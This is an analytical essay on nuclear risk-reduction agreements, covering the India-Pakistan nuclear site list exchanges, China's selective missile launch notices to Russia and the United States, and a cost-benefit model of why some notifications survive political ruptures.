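*Through the Sands of Time* (Akhtar and Neog, 2024) reprints the treaty's three short articles in full. Article I forbids each country to take part in any action aimed at destroying or damaging "any nuclear installation or facility" in the other. The definition covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of nuclear fuel or of significant amounts of radioactive material. It does not distinguish between civilian and military sites. Article II requires each country to give the other the latitude and longitude of its sites every 1 January and whenever anything changes. Article III deals with ratification.

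The agreement does not provide for inspections. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts to help carry it out, but India feared that Pakistan would use the clause to introduce inspections, and Pakistan gave way. The agreement gives neither government a forum for raising doubts about the other's list.

The 1999 lists, the only ones to have become public, gave positions in degrees and minutes but left out the seconds. They were much vaguer than the precise locations that NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* says the lists contain. One minute of latitude is nearly two kilometers, and Mehmood adds a further margin because the stated point may not be the site's exact position. He concludes that an entry places a site somewhere within a circle with a radius of three to six kilometers, an area of up to about 113 square kilometers. For some sensitive sites, the governments gave the coordinates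 of a nearby town.

The lists may also be incomplete. In January 1992, a week after the first exchange, a news agency quoted anonymous Pakistani officials as saying that India had left out important sites. Neither government confirmed the report. Mehmood argues that an omission would not break the agreement, because Article II lets each country choose which sites to list. This seems to conflict with the text, which refers to "its nuclear installations and facilities" and does not permit omissions. He may be right about how both governments treat the article in practice, since by his account neither has publicly accused the other of violating it.

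Article I forbids attacks on any site that meets the definition, whether or not it is listed. But a pilot can't avoid a site he doesn't know about, so a government gains from listing a plant that the other side might hit by mistake. It gains little from revealing one that is still secret. The lists are likely to be most complete for the reactors and large plants that the other country already knew about.

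An analyst might still learn a little from a new entry, or from seeing which suspected sites the other government acknowledges, but that government can prevent this by leaving a site off its list. Akhtar and Neog, one Pakistani and one Indian, accept that nobody outside the two governments can tell how complete the lists are.

### The record through five crises

India's foreign ministry described the exchange of lists on 1 January 2026 as the 35th in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). The two governments have exchanged lists every year since 1 January 1992. The table shows how soon the lists were due after each of this century's main crises.

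| Crisis | Next exchange of lists | Time since the crisis began | Missile test notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military standoff after an attack on India's parliament, December 2001 | 1 January 2002 | Under three weeks, with the armies still mobilized | Only the 1999 promise applied |
| Attacks in Mumbai, November 2008 | 1 January 2009 | Five weeks | 2005 agreement in force |
| Attack on an Indian army base at Uri and Indian raids across the Line of Control, September 2016 | 1 January 2017 | Over three months | 2005 agreement in force |
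| Indian air strike at Balakot and air combat, February 2019 | 1 January 2020 | Ten months | 2005 agreement in force |
| Fighting in May 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Nearly eight months | 2005 agreement in force; no clear public confirmation of notices since |

The unbroken run is a little less impressive than it looks, because the two governments had months to calm down before the exchanges of 2017, 2020 and 2026. The exchange of January 2002 was the hardest test, because hundreds of thousands of soldiers were facing each other across the border at the time. In January 2009, the governments exchanged lists while India was still angry about the Mumbai attacks. Article II's duty to report changes could fall due in the middle of a crisis, but neither government publicizes these updates, so there is no similar record to judge.

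Test notices show how a crisis affects communication better than the lists of nuclear sites do, because either country may want to test a missile at any time of year. However, the notices are secret. Alberque and colleagues report missing notices but no suspension of the 2005 agreement in 2008, 2016 or 2019. Neither government is therefore likely to have formally stopped sending notices during those crises, though either could have skipped a few without outsiders finding out.

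### After the fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed tourists at Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India responded by putting the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides the rivers that flow through both countries, "in abeyance". ThePrint reported that Pakistan claimed the right to do the same to "all bilateral agreements" with India, which covered both the lists of nuclear sites and the missile test notices. The two countries fought in May.

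India and Pakistan exchanged their lists of nuclear sites as usual on 1 January 2026, and both foreign ministries confirmed it that day. The Pakistani ministry's *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026) records that Pakistani officials gave their list to an Indian diplomat in Islamabad, while Indian officials gave theirs to a Pakistani diplomat in New Delhi. Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026) quotes the same account from India's ministry.

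The missile notices have no such confirmation. India tested an Agni-5 again in August 2025. Deccan Herald's *Pakistan criticises India's recent Agni missile test* quotes a Pakistani spokesperson as saying that the test "undermines peace, security and strategic stability". He criticised the missile and India's arms purchases. In March 2024, by contrast, Pakistan had complained about the timing of the notice. If India had given no notice in 2025, Pakistan would have had a much stronger complaint to lead with, but this is only weak evidence that India sent one.

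A second hint is a Chatham House article about "an imminent Indian ballistic missile test", which the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA) cites. Chatham House, a London research institute, published it on 19 December 2025. Outsiders probably knew about the test from India's public warnings to ships and aircraft, which don't show that India also notified Pakistan directly.

The agreement could easily have ended in October 2025, when its fourth five-year term ran out, five months after the fighting. It renews automatically unless one side gives notice that it intends to withdraw. Alberque and colleagues, writing in May 2026, mention no withdrawal and still count it among the existing notification agreements.

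The Indus Waters Treaty was still on hold a year after the fighting, when a reporter raised it at a briefing (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Transcript of the Weekly Press Briefing by the Spokesperson*, 2026). Pakistan lies downstream and depends on the rivers, so India could suspend the treaty knowing that most of the harm would fall on Pakistan. It could not do the same with the Non-Attack Agreement, which protects both countries' reactors. Another exchange that serves both sides has also continued. At a ministry briefing in July 2026, a reporter said that the two governments had just exchanged lists of the prisoners they held, though he thought the numbers didn't match.

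### Whether the lists are useful or a ritual

Toby Dalton, a nuclear policy analyst whose criticism Mehmood discusses, considers the Non-Attack Agreement mostly symbolic. In his view, each country leaves the other's nuclear sites alone because it fears retaliation, and satellite images have made the lists redundant.

Mehmood replies that satellites can miss underground or camouflaged buildings, and that neither India nor Pakistan can watch all of the other's territory. This is true, but a government is also most likely to leave the sites it hides from satellites off its list. His better argument is that the lists can prevent mistakes in war, because they let each military mark areas that its aircraft and missiles must avoid. Coordinates too vague to aim at are still good enough for that. But war plans are secret, so he can only presume that the two militaries use the lists this way. He also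 thinks the agreement allowed both countries to spend less on air defenses around their nuclear plants.

The lists did not remove the fear of a deliberate attack. On 28 May 1998, hours before its first nuclear tests, Pakistan summoned India's high commissioner and warned of the consequences if India struck its nuclear sites. Pakistani officials also suspected that Israel might take part. India denied any such plan and cited the Non-Attack Agreement, under which the two governments had exchanged lists less than five months earlier. Pakistan's suspicion was reasonable in one respect, since a government planning a surprise attack would still hand over its list on time to avoid raising alarm.

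Each government would learn more from a missed exchange than from a completed one. After 35 years, a government that failed to deliver its list would cause alarm and have to explain itself, so each has a reason to continue even if neither learns anything from the coordinates. The promise not to attack each other's nuclear sites matters more than the lists, and the exchange is a useful ritual because it lets both governments repeat that promise in public every year with little effort.

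The promise's narrow scope has probably helped. India proposed in 1994 and again in 1998 to extend it to cities and economic targets, and Pakistan refused. According to Mehmood, Pakistan relies on the threat to such targets to deter an Indian army much stronger than its own. Nuclear plants were easier to give up as targets, because in 1983 Pakistan had threatened to attack India's plants only in retaliation for an attack on its own, and it no longer needed that threat if India promised not to attack.

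## China's selective notices

China has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009 but has none with the United States. The agreement requires each country to announce long-range missiles that it fires in the other's direction. The United States has sought a regular arrangement with China for years. It has publicly confirmed receiving notice of two Chinese tests, both into the Pacific, in September 2024 and July 2026. No agreement required China to send either notice, so China could decide how much warning to give.

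### What China agreed to tell Russia

China and Russia signed their agreement in Beijing on 13 October 2009, during a visit by Vladimir Putin, then prime minister. According to Alberque and colleagues, it applies to ballistic missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometers, so it includes many intermediate-range missiles that the US-Soviet agreement of 1988 leaves out. But China must announce launches of these missiles only to the west, northwest, north and northeast, and Russia only to the east, northeast, south and southeast. Both must announce space launches in any direction.

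If China fires a long-range missile from its east coast at a target in its western desert, it should notify Russia, because the missile flies west. If a Chinese submarine fires the same missile southeast into the Pacific, China does not have to notify Russia. The ICBM that Russia launched from Plesetsk in August 2026 flew east to Kamchatka, so both this agreement and the 1988 one covered it.

A country must send its notice between 30 days and 24 hours before the launch. The notice gives the type of missile or rocket, the date and time, the launch area and, for a missile, the expected impact area. It stays valid for 14 days, compared with four under the 1988 agreement. The country must report the launch in a second message within 48 hours.

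The agreement also let either country, after the first five years, skip advance notice of two launches a year that it would otherwise have to announce. This probably made the agreement easier for Beijing to accept, because it could still test a new missile without warning. But it also means that Russia may get no warning of the launches it would most like to know about, and that a missing notice does not prove a violation.

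Moscow wanted the agreement because of where Chinese missiles flew. Alberque and colleagues write that China fires most of its ICBM tests north or northeast, towards Russian territory. *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific* (Liang 2026) instead describes decades of tests aimed at western China. The directions listed in the agreement cover both. In April 2008 Putin told President George W. Bush that his foreign minister was working hard to get an agreement with Beijing. China had never joined the Hague Code, so Russia could not get Chinese notices through it.

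As missiles fly farther, the direction of a launch becomes a less reliable sign of which countries the missile could hit. In 2021 China tested a weapon that travels part of the way around the earth in orbit before it comes down. Such a weapon could hit Russia even if China launched it away from Russia.

The two governments presented the agreement mainly as a sign of friendship. Its preamble is about trust and does not mention nuclear war. Li Daguang of China's National Defense University told Chinese media that the agreement showed a special relationship, because missile launches are "core state secrets rarely disclosed to other countries", Reuters reported. Russia gave a more practical purpose when it ratified the agreement in 2010, which was to prevent "possible unclear situations", according to Interfax's *Medvedev signs into law bill ratifying Russian-Chinese agreement on missile launch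 notification*.

China's State Council (2020) announced that the two defense ministers had extended the agreement by ten years on 15 December 2020, a day before it would have expired. It now runs until 16 December 2030. The Russian Foreign Ministry said that the agreement had "proven to be efficient", according to TASS's *Russia-China deal on notifying of missile launches shows mutual trust, Moscow says*. Outsiders can't check this because the notices are confidential. The extension is somewhat better evidence than the praise, since Russia would have had little reason to renew the agreement if China had been ignoring it.

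### Why China has no such agreement with the United States

China and the United States have other ways to communicate. They set up a presidential hotline in 1998 and a defense hotline in 2008, though many attempts to use them have failed. In 2014 they signed a memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities, but it does not oblige either country to announce anything.

Chinese officials have given several reasons for their reluctance to accept regular launch notices. China has fewer nuclear weapons than the United States or Russia, and it protects many of its missiles by hiding them and moving them by road. In the Chinese view, a country in this position reveals more than its rivals when all follow the same transparency rules. Regular notices could show how often China tests its missiles and how they operate. Alberque and colleagues' account of these concerns draws partly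 on unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, which their publisher, Pacific Forum, helps to run.

This argument has weakened as China's arsenal has grown. Rodgers, Lin and Li (2026), in *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement*, estimate that it grew from 200 weapons to over 600 in six years. The argument is also stronger against a data exchange like New START's than against launch notices, because a notice gives the launch location of one test missile without revealing where China is hiding the others.

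Alberque and colleagues suggest that China may also worry that American intelligence would learn from a notice when to watch. With a day's warning, the United States could send ships and aircraft to observe the missile. This is a real disadvantage, but China already accepts much of it when it tests over the high seas, because it publishes warnings to ships and aircraft. Analysts concluded from the warnings before the July 2026 test that China had planned a second launch and cancelled it. Chinese tracking ships are another clue to a test, and ul Khaliq (2026), in *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine over Pacific Ocean*, reports that a maritime intelligence company had found two in the Pacific.

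Secrecy is a better reason not to announce tests inside China, which Liang says often become public only when other countries disclose them. But China agreed to tell Russia about many of these tests, and limited the risk by keeping the notices confidential and reserving the right to omit some launches. It could ask Washington for the same terms.

Chinese officials also object that established missile powers wrote the Hague Code to suit themselves and neglected developing countries that want space programs. They would rather discuss such rules at the United Nations, where every state has a voice. This objection does not rule out an agreement with the United States, because China could help write the terms, as it did for its agreement with Russia.

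China's most serious objection applies whatever a notice contains. Chinese officials have sometimes argued that launch notices should be part of a wider settlement that deals with the imbalance between nuclear arsenals. In the early 1980s, Soviet negotiators also refused to separate launch notices from a larger treaty, but they gave up that position in 1988. Alberque and colleagues think Beijing also worries that reducing the risk of accidents would encourage American forces to take more chances near China. If American commanders are cautious partly because an accident could escalate, making accidents less dangerous has a disadvantage for China.

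American officials explain China's reluctance differently. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military, which Alberque and colleagues quote, says that Beijing seems to view military contacts as "a tool to punish or reward the United States". China's behavior offers some support for this view. It cut off defense contacts in August 2022 and resumed them only after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023. China gave both of its notices to Washington while the two militaries were talking. *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication* (Jiang, 2026) reports that they held maritime safety talks in Hawaii less than six weeks before the July 2026 test. China has therefore not yet shown whether it would warn the United States of a test during a crisis.

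But the Pentagon's explanation leaves out geography. Between 1980 and 2024 China did not fire long-range test missiles into the Pacific, and American tests there did not threaten Chinese territory, so neither country often had to decide whether a test missile heading its way was an attack. Alberque and colleagues similarly say that China and India have no launch notification agreement because neither tests missiles towards the other. Yet China has agreed to notify India of large exercises near their disputed border and of military aircraft flying within ten kilometers of it. China evidently accepts advance notices where its forces and a neighbor's might misread each other. If so, it had much more reason to notify the United States once it began firing missiles into the Pacific.

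### The test of September 2024

On 25 September 2024 China fired an ICBM more than 11,000 kilometers into the Pacific. The defense ministry said it had informed "relevant countries" and warned ships to stay away, which it presented as proof of openness (Jiang, *China says it issued advance notice before ICBM launch*, 2024). The Pentagon confirmed that the United States had received notice, and a spokesperson called it "a good thing" (Mothership, *US confirms China gave advance notice of ICBM test fire*, 2024).

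France confirmed that it had also been notified, but the president of French Polynesia complained that China had not told his government. The missile had come down near the Marquesas Islands, which are part of French Polynesia. Alberque and colleagues also list Australia, New Zealand and Japan among the countries that China told.

Japan's government said it had received no warning, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. But Japan warned ships about falling rocket stages, according to Alberque and colleagues, so it may have received a hazard warning that did not mention a missile. Reports also differ on how far ahead China sent its notices. Rodgers and colleagues say less than 24 hours, while Asia Society's *PLA Watch 25* says about 24 hours.

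### The submarine launch of July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine in the South China Sea fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. It flew about 7,000 kilometers and landed between Kiribati and Tuvalu. China had never before fired a submarine-launched ballistic missile into international waters. Xinhua's *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026) quotes the navy as saying that China had notified "relevant countries", without naming them.

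The United States was one of them. In *US criticizes China for short notice ahead of missile test*, Martina reports that a State Department official said the notice arrived "only a few hours before the launch" and lacked detail. Asia Society also lists Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Papua New Guinea and Taiwan. New Zealand's foreign minister said his country had only "hours" of warning. Rodgers and colleagues report that Japan also had a few hours, but Australia had about 23 hours.

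A month later in Geneva, the American delegate said that China had not told every country concerned and had given those it did tell at most two hours' notice, according to a paraphrase in *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026) by CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. The two-hour figure conflicts with the Australian one and is lower than "a few hours" suggests. In every account, Washington got less than the 24 hours' notice that China has promised Russia.

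A few hours' notice gave China most of the protection it needed, because American warning crews could learn of the test before their satellites detected the missile. The same was true of Russia's even shorter notice of the Dnipro strike. A longer warning is more useful to pilots, ships' captains and island governments. If Australia received 23 hours' notice, China can't have gained much secrecy by telling Washington later, because Australia is a close American ally and could have passed the news on.

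Earlier notice also gives other governments more time to protest. After China gave notice of the July test, Japan urged it to reconsider, and news organizations in Australia, New Zealand and Japan reported the coming launch. China's notices to Russia avoid this problem because Russia has agreed to keep them confidential.

### The appeal by 41 governments

American officials welcomed the 2024 notice but were much harsher in 2026. Three days after the July test, one official told The Washington Times (2026) that it was "irresponsible" to launch such missiles without taking part in a regular notification arrangement. On 11 August the United States and 40 other governments took the complaint to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva.

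In their joint statement, which the US mission published, the signatories criticized "recent missile testing activity in the Pacific area" without naming China. They called on all countries, and nuclear-weapon states in particular, to announce ICBM, SLBM and space launches at least 24 hours ahead. They said each notice should give the general class of missile or rocket, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. They also said countries should warn ships and aircraft, including those near the expected landing area.

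The signatories argued that such arrangements "do not constrain any nation's military development or operational needs" (Gokce, 2026). They promised to "hold accountable" any state that fell short of its responsibilities (dpa-AFX, 2026). All 41 governments subscribe to the Hague Code, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. Indonesia supported the appeal without signing it.

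The Code sets no deadline for notices, although Rodgers and colleagues say that it already requires 24 hours. Liang reports that the Code's subscribers have privately recommended the 24-hour standard, and that both the 1988 agreement and China's agreement with Russia contain it. The 41 governments were therefore asking China to give other countries as much warning as it had promised Russia.

Li Chijiang, China's disarmament ambassador, rejected the statement at the same meeting. He said China's goodwill in giving notice "should not be hijacked by geopolitical calculations", according to Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against 'political manipulation'* (2026). He also said that China was not a member of the Hague Code and so did not have to follow it. He accused the United States of double standards, and the foreign ministry repeated the charge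 the next day, according to Xinhua's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026). Russia rejected the appeal too, but on the grounds that it already gave Washington such notices.

Li was right that the Code did not bind China. He also had some reason to complain about double standards, because the United States took years to start sending notices under the Code, and China can't read them. But China could deal with that complaint by joining the Code or by accepting the regular arrangement that Washington has been seeking.

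American tests also follow a different route. In Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026), Robert Underwood of the Pacific Center for Island Security said that missiles flying from the American West Coast to the Marshall Islands do not cross island states on the way, whereas the Chinese missile did.

### Whether public pressure helps

Alberque and colleagues think that China sent other governments its first notice, about the 2024 test, partly because it feared their disapproval. According to Rodgers and colleagues, Chinese diplomats later cited the notice as evidence of China's transparency at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This would make it awkward for China to stop sending notices.

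However, praise did not persuade China to give more warning. The Pentagon welcomed the 2024 notice, but the 2026 notice gave no more time before the launch and, if Asia Society is right, gave much less. Criticism might not work any better. China warned several governments of the July test, and 41 countries still publicly rebuked China, so Chinese officials could conclude that giving notice had not benefited them.

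Some of China's critics objected to the test itself, and would have done so even if China had given a full day's notice. The prime minister of the Solomon Islands said he did not want China, America or "anybody" testing in the region. New Zealand's foreign minister complained that the missile had landed in the South Pacific's nuclear-free zone. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on August 18, 2026* (2026) records a question about Palau's president, who wanted Pacific island countries to form a "united front" against such tests.

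Public pressure is therefore more likely to keep China giving some notice than to make it give notice earlier. China has its own safety reasons to warn Washington, and Li complained about the criticism without threatening to stop the notices. A private agreement might achieve more, because China could keep its notices confidential and would get American notices in return. In May 2026, before the submarine test, Alberque and colleagues recommended that Presidents Trump and Xi commit to talks building on the 2024 notice.

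The reported points of the statement that Trump, Xi and Putin issued in Shenzhen in November 2026 do not include launch notices. China's next test into the Pacific will be better evidence of its position. A full day's notice to Washington would suggest that the appeal or the talks had some effect, while a launch with no notice would suggest that the criticism had backfired.

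## Why some notifications survive a rupture

Notices are most likely to survive a break between two governments when they protect the government sending them. Russia kept sending launch notifications, which serve this purpose, but on the first day of the suspension it stopped sending New START's movement and status notices, which did not. Launch notifications also had their own agreement, a permanently staffed office to send them, and satellites that would have detected the launches anyway, and any of these could have helped them survive. The other cases weaken some of these explanations, but they are too few to single out one cause.

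### Cooperation between enemies

Governments that distrust each other may still want to avoid the same accident. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005), Schelling argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had a common interest in avoiding false alarms and misunderstandings that could start a war neither had planned. This interest, he wrote, "does not depend on trust and good faith". He thought the two governments might struggle to reach a real understanding unless both admitted their distrust. Schelling and Morton Halperin made cooperation between potential enemies the basis of their 1961 book, *Strategy and Arms Control*.

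On this view, the reason for launch notices survives a collapse in relations. It may even become stronger, because a warning crew is more likely to mistake a test for an attack when its government already fears one.

Schelling also saw that small agreements can be hard to reach, because a single measure often favors one side. Negotiators can even out the advantages by combining many measures in a package, but each piece may be too lopsided for one side to accept on its own. Launch notices were balanced enough to stand alone, which helps explain why the two governments could take them out of the START draft in 1988. Inspections and data exchanges were harder to separate, because each side mainly wanted the other's information and gave up its own to get it.

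*Coordination and Collaboration* (Stein 1982) distinguishes two problems that states solve through agreements. Limiting arms is usually a collaboration problem. Both sides would prefer that neither arms than that both do, but each is better off arming, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agreement to escape the dilemma has to define cheating and let each side detect it.

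In a coordination problem, both sides mainly want to avoid the same bad outcome, such as two cars colliding at an intersection. The drivers need a rule about who goes first, but nobody has to police it, because a driver who ignores it may crash. Stein writes in *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990) that "any actor that departs from it hurts only itself". Snidal, in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985), likewise warned against treating every cooperation problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma, and argued that coordination problems lead to institutions that differ in their stability and formality.

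Launch notices are only partly a coordination problem. If a notice protects its sender whatever the rival does, neither government faces a dilemma about whether to send one, but they still need to agree on the channel, form and timing so that the right people read it before the launch. Norway had good reason to warn Russia in 1994, and did, but its letter apparently never reached the radar crews. The 1988 agreement dealt with much of this delivery problem.

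This assumes that governments care about their own safety and not only about their lead over a rival. Stein points out that two states have no common interests if they care only about relative advantage. Such states would see no value in a warning that made both sides equally safe.

### Information that a rival could use

A state may refuse inspections even if it is keeping its promises. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a deal between a state that could secretly build weapons and another that monitors it. The monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain more by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring meets both conditions.

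Sometimes satellites and spies can provide the minimum monitoring an agreement needs without the other side's help. Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites are why the SALT I talks succeeded after similar negotiations over a missile freeze had failed in 1964. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because those missiles were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own sensitive plants. Negotiators made progress once the United States proposed inspecting only one production plant, with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

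Inspections are most dangerous to a state when its other secrets are in the same place as what inspectors want to see. In the 1990s inspectors wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But Saddam also lived in them, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 and still obstructed inspectors, which American officials took as evidence of guilt. Russia was in a similar position in 2023, when Ukraine was attacking bases that American inspectors wanted to visit. Its refusal to admit them is therefore weak evidence that it was exceeding New START's limits.

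Coe and Vaynman's theory is about deals that limit weapons, and the 1988 launch notification agreement doesn't limit any. Their argument about exposure still applies, because they count voluntary reports among the disclosures from which a rival can draw conclusions the reporting state didn't intend. New START's movement notices revealed more as they accumulated, whereas a launch notice reveals only the planned date, the launch area and the impact area.

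### A simple model

Suppose that a government is deciding whether to keep sending a notice after a rupture. Five things affect its choice:

- s is the sender's benefit, meaning what the government gains when the rival receives its notice.
- b is the value to the government of the rival's own notices.
- q is the chance that the rival will stop sending notices in reply if the government stops.
- c is the cost of disclosure, including effort, lost secrets and embarrassment.
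- p is the political gain from stopping, for example by showing anger or denying the rival something it wants.

If the government continues, and the rival does too, its total gain is s + b − c. If it stops, it gains p and has a chance of 1 − q of still receiving the rival's notices. Continuing is better when:

s + b − c > p + (1 − q)·b

This simplifies to:

s + q·b > c + p

Nobody has measured these quantities, and the numbers in the table only illustrate how they combine. The same model can describe inspections if s is the benefit of hosting inspectors and b is the benefit of sending them.

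| Disclosure | s | b | q | c | p | s + q·b | c + p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch notices, 2023 | 5 | 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 9.5 | 4 | Continue |
| Launch notices, if the rival would not stop in reply | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | Continue |
| Inspections, 2023 | 1 | 4 | 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 4.6 | 9 | Stop |
| Inspections in peacetime | 1 | 4 | 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 4.6 | 3 | Continue |
| Movement and status notices, 2023 | 0 | 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 2.7 | 4 | Stop |
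| Russia's Hague Code notices, 2008 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Stop |

In 2023, Russia has more to gain from continuing launch notices than from stopping them. Being understood is worth 5 to Russia, and a 0.9 chance of losing American notices worth 5 if it stopped adds another 4.5. The total of 9.5 is well above the 4 that Russia could save or gain by stopping. For inspections, continuing is worth only 4.6, while stopping is worth 9. Even if the United States were certain to end its own inspections in reply, the 4.6 would rise only to 5.

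The disclosure cost of inspections must have been lower before the war, when nobody was attacking the bases. At the 2023 value of 5, Russia would have refused inspections even if it gained nothing politically by refusing, yet both countries used nearly all of their inspections until the pandemic. If the cost was 3, and neither government had anything to gain politically by stopping, both would have accepted inspections.

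In the table, movement notices match launch notices on both harm from disclosure and political gain. They did not survive the rupture because the only thing a state gained by telling its rival that a missile had gone into storage was similar notices in return.

If there is no threat of retaliation (q = 0), launch notices still pass, by 5 to 4, because they protect the sender. The result would be the same if the rival had already stopped, since the sender would have no incoming notices left to lose. This matches Stein's strict definition of a self-enforcing arrangement, in which a state that breaks the rules suffers at once from its own action rather than from the other side's response. But the margin is now small, and the government would stop if the political gain from stopping rose from 3 to more than 4.

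An arrangement that depends only on reciprocity has no such protection. In 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union were observing a moratorium on nuclear tests without a formal agreement. Schelling thought each side was probably holding back because if it resumed testing, the other would too. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

The sender's benefit is hard to distinguish from reciprocity while both governments are still sending notices. If s were 0 in the first row, launch notices would still pass, by 4.5 to 4. Russia may therefore have kept sending notices since 2023 to protect itself, or merely to keep receiving American ones. Its notice of the Oreshnik strike on Dnipro in 2024 is better evidence of a sender's benefit, because no agreement required that notice or promised American notices of similar launches in return.

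### How the model fits the other cases

How much a country gains from sending a notice depends on what its rival would know without it. Russia already notified the United States directly of its ICBM and SLBM launches, so it gained almost nothing from the Hague Code notices it stopped sending in 2008.

The values of b and q were also low, because the United States sent nothing through the Code, and Russia, as a subscriber, could still read other members' notices. So even a minor complaint about the Code's rules was enough to make stopping worthwhile. The same reasoning applies to New START's launch notification clause. Russia could abandon it in 2023 without making an American false alarm more likely, because the 1988 agreement required the same basic warning.

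The political gain from stopping can also fade quickly, which would explain why Russia soon restored the air safety line over Syria. Stein would expect a brief interruption like this, since he describes breaking a coordination rule as a public way to press the other side for a better arrangement, even though it also hurts the side that breaks the rule.

The BrahMos accident of 2022 is the hardest case for the model, because India had a great deal to gain from calling Pakistan promptly and did not do so. The model can explain this only if admitting the mistake, or speaking before officers knew the facts, would have harmed India badly. That may be true, but the only evidence for it is India's silence.

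The model also doesn't explain why the United States kept sending movement notices for three months after Russia had stopped, when it was getting nothing in return. It may have wanted to support its claim that the treaty was still in force, or to make it easy for Russia to return. Either motive would make p negative, because stopping would have been politically damaging.

### Rival explanations

Launch notifications may have survived because they had their own agreement, so a government could suspend New START without affecting them. A party that wanted to end that agreement under its terms had to give a year's notice. This probably helped, but a separate agreement does not guarantee survival. The two US-Russian agreements of 2000 never took effect. India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which mainly protects Pakistan, even though it was a separate agreement. Russia also gave notice of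 the Oreshnik launch, though it had no legal duty to.

The two sides may have made a separate agreement on launch notices because both benefited from them. According to the Reagan Library statement, they split the notices from START because they already agreed on them. Schelling's argument implies that balanced measures are easier to detach from a package. If so, the notices most likely to survive are also the ones most likely to have their own agreement.

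Routine is another possible explanation, and Peskov hinted at it when he called the Oreshnik warning automatic. An officer who has sent the same kind of message for decades may keep sending it unless ordered to stop. But the risk reduction centers also carried New START's movement notices, and Russia stopped those at once. Routine makes it easier to deliver a notice on time, but the Russian government could override it.

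Satellite detection may matter more. A government loses little by announcing a launch that its rival will detect within minutes, and the rival will know if a notice is missing. This explanation overlaps with the benefit to the sender of avoiding a false alarm, since only a launch that can be detected can cause one. But visibility alone isn't enough. India did not promptly explain the BrahMos accident, which Pakistan could see for itself, and China has no regular arrangement to tell the United States about tests that American satellites can detect.

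Russia may also keep its promise because it wants to look responsible, as Peskov's remarks after the Oreshnik strike suggest. Sending notices takes little effort and can make a government look responsible even while it breaks larger commitments. But in 2008 Russia stopped sending the Hague Code notices, which went to over a hundred governments, and kept sending the confidential ones to Washington. If it had cared mainly about its reputation, it would have had more reason to keep the Hague Code notices. Reputation better explains China's notices, since China chose to publicize them.

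Alberque and colleagues conclude from the same history that modest, clearly defined bilateral agreements last, while broad and intrusive systems often fail because the parties lack shared security interests. The failure of the Joint Data Exchange Center supports this conclusion. But the movement notices were also modest and clearly defined, and they failed along with the larger treaty. A notice's scope therefore seems to matter less to its survival than what its sender gains from it and what other commitments it depends on.

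### The cases side by side

The table sets the main cases against these explanations. The entries on benefit and public credit are judgements.

| Case | Outcome | Sender's benefit | Own binding agreement | Existing staffed channel | Rival could detect the event anyway | Public credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch notices, 1988 agreement | Both governments say they continue | High | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some |
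| Strategic exercise notices | Agreement in force | Moderate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | In force | High | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Syria line | Suspended, then restored | High | A memorandum | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Oreshnik notice, 2024 | Sent | High | No | Yes | Yes | High |
| China's notices to the United States | Sent in 2024 and 2026 | Moderate | No | Unclear | Yes | High |
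| India-Pakistan missile test notices | In force, with complaints of late or missing notices | High | Yes | Diplomats | Probably | Little |
| India-Pakistan site lists | Exchanged every year | Moderate | Yes | Diplomats | Large sites only | High |
| New START movement and status notices | Stopped | None | No | Yes | In part | Little |
| New START inspections | Stopped | Low | No | Yes | No | Some |
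| Russia's Hague Code notices | Stopped | Near zero | No | A website | By some members | Some |
| Pre- and Post-Launch Notification System | Never started | Low | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
| Joint Data Exchange Center | Never opened | Moderate | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
| India's BrahMos accident | No prompt notice | High | Unclear | Yes | Yes | None |

All eight of the notices and arrangements that continued gave the sender a moderate or high benefit. Of the six that failed, only the data exchange center and notification of the BrahMos accident would have offered that much. The center's practical demands and the embarrassment of the accident could explain why those two failed anyway.

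Having a separate agreement fits the table nearly as well, since most of the arrangements that lasted had one. The main exceptions are the Oreshnik notice and China's notices to Washington, which were sent without an agreement, and the two projects of 2000, which had agreements but never started. Having an existing channel distinguishes successes from failures less well, because New START's notices and inspections failed despite having one. Visibility is little better, since Pakistan could also detect the BrahMos missile, and Washington could detect the launches that the 2000 system would have covered.

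### Limits of the comparison

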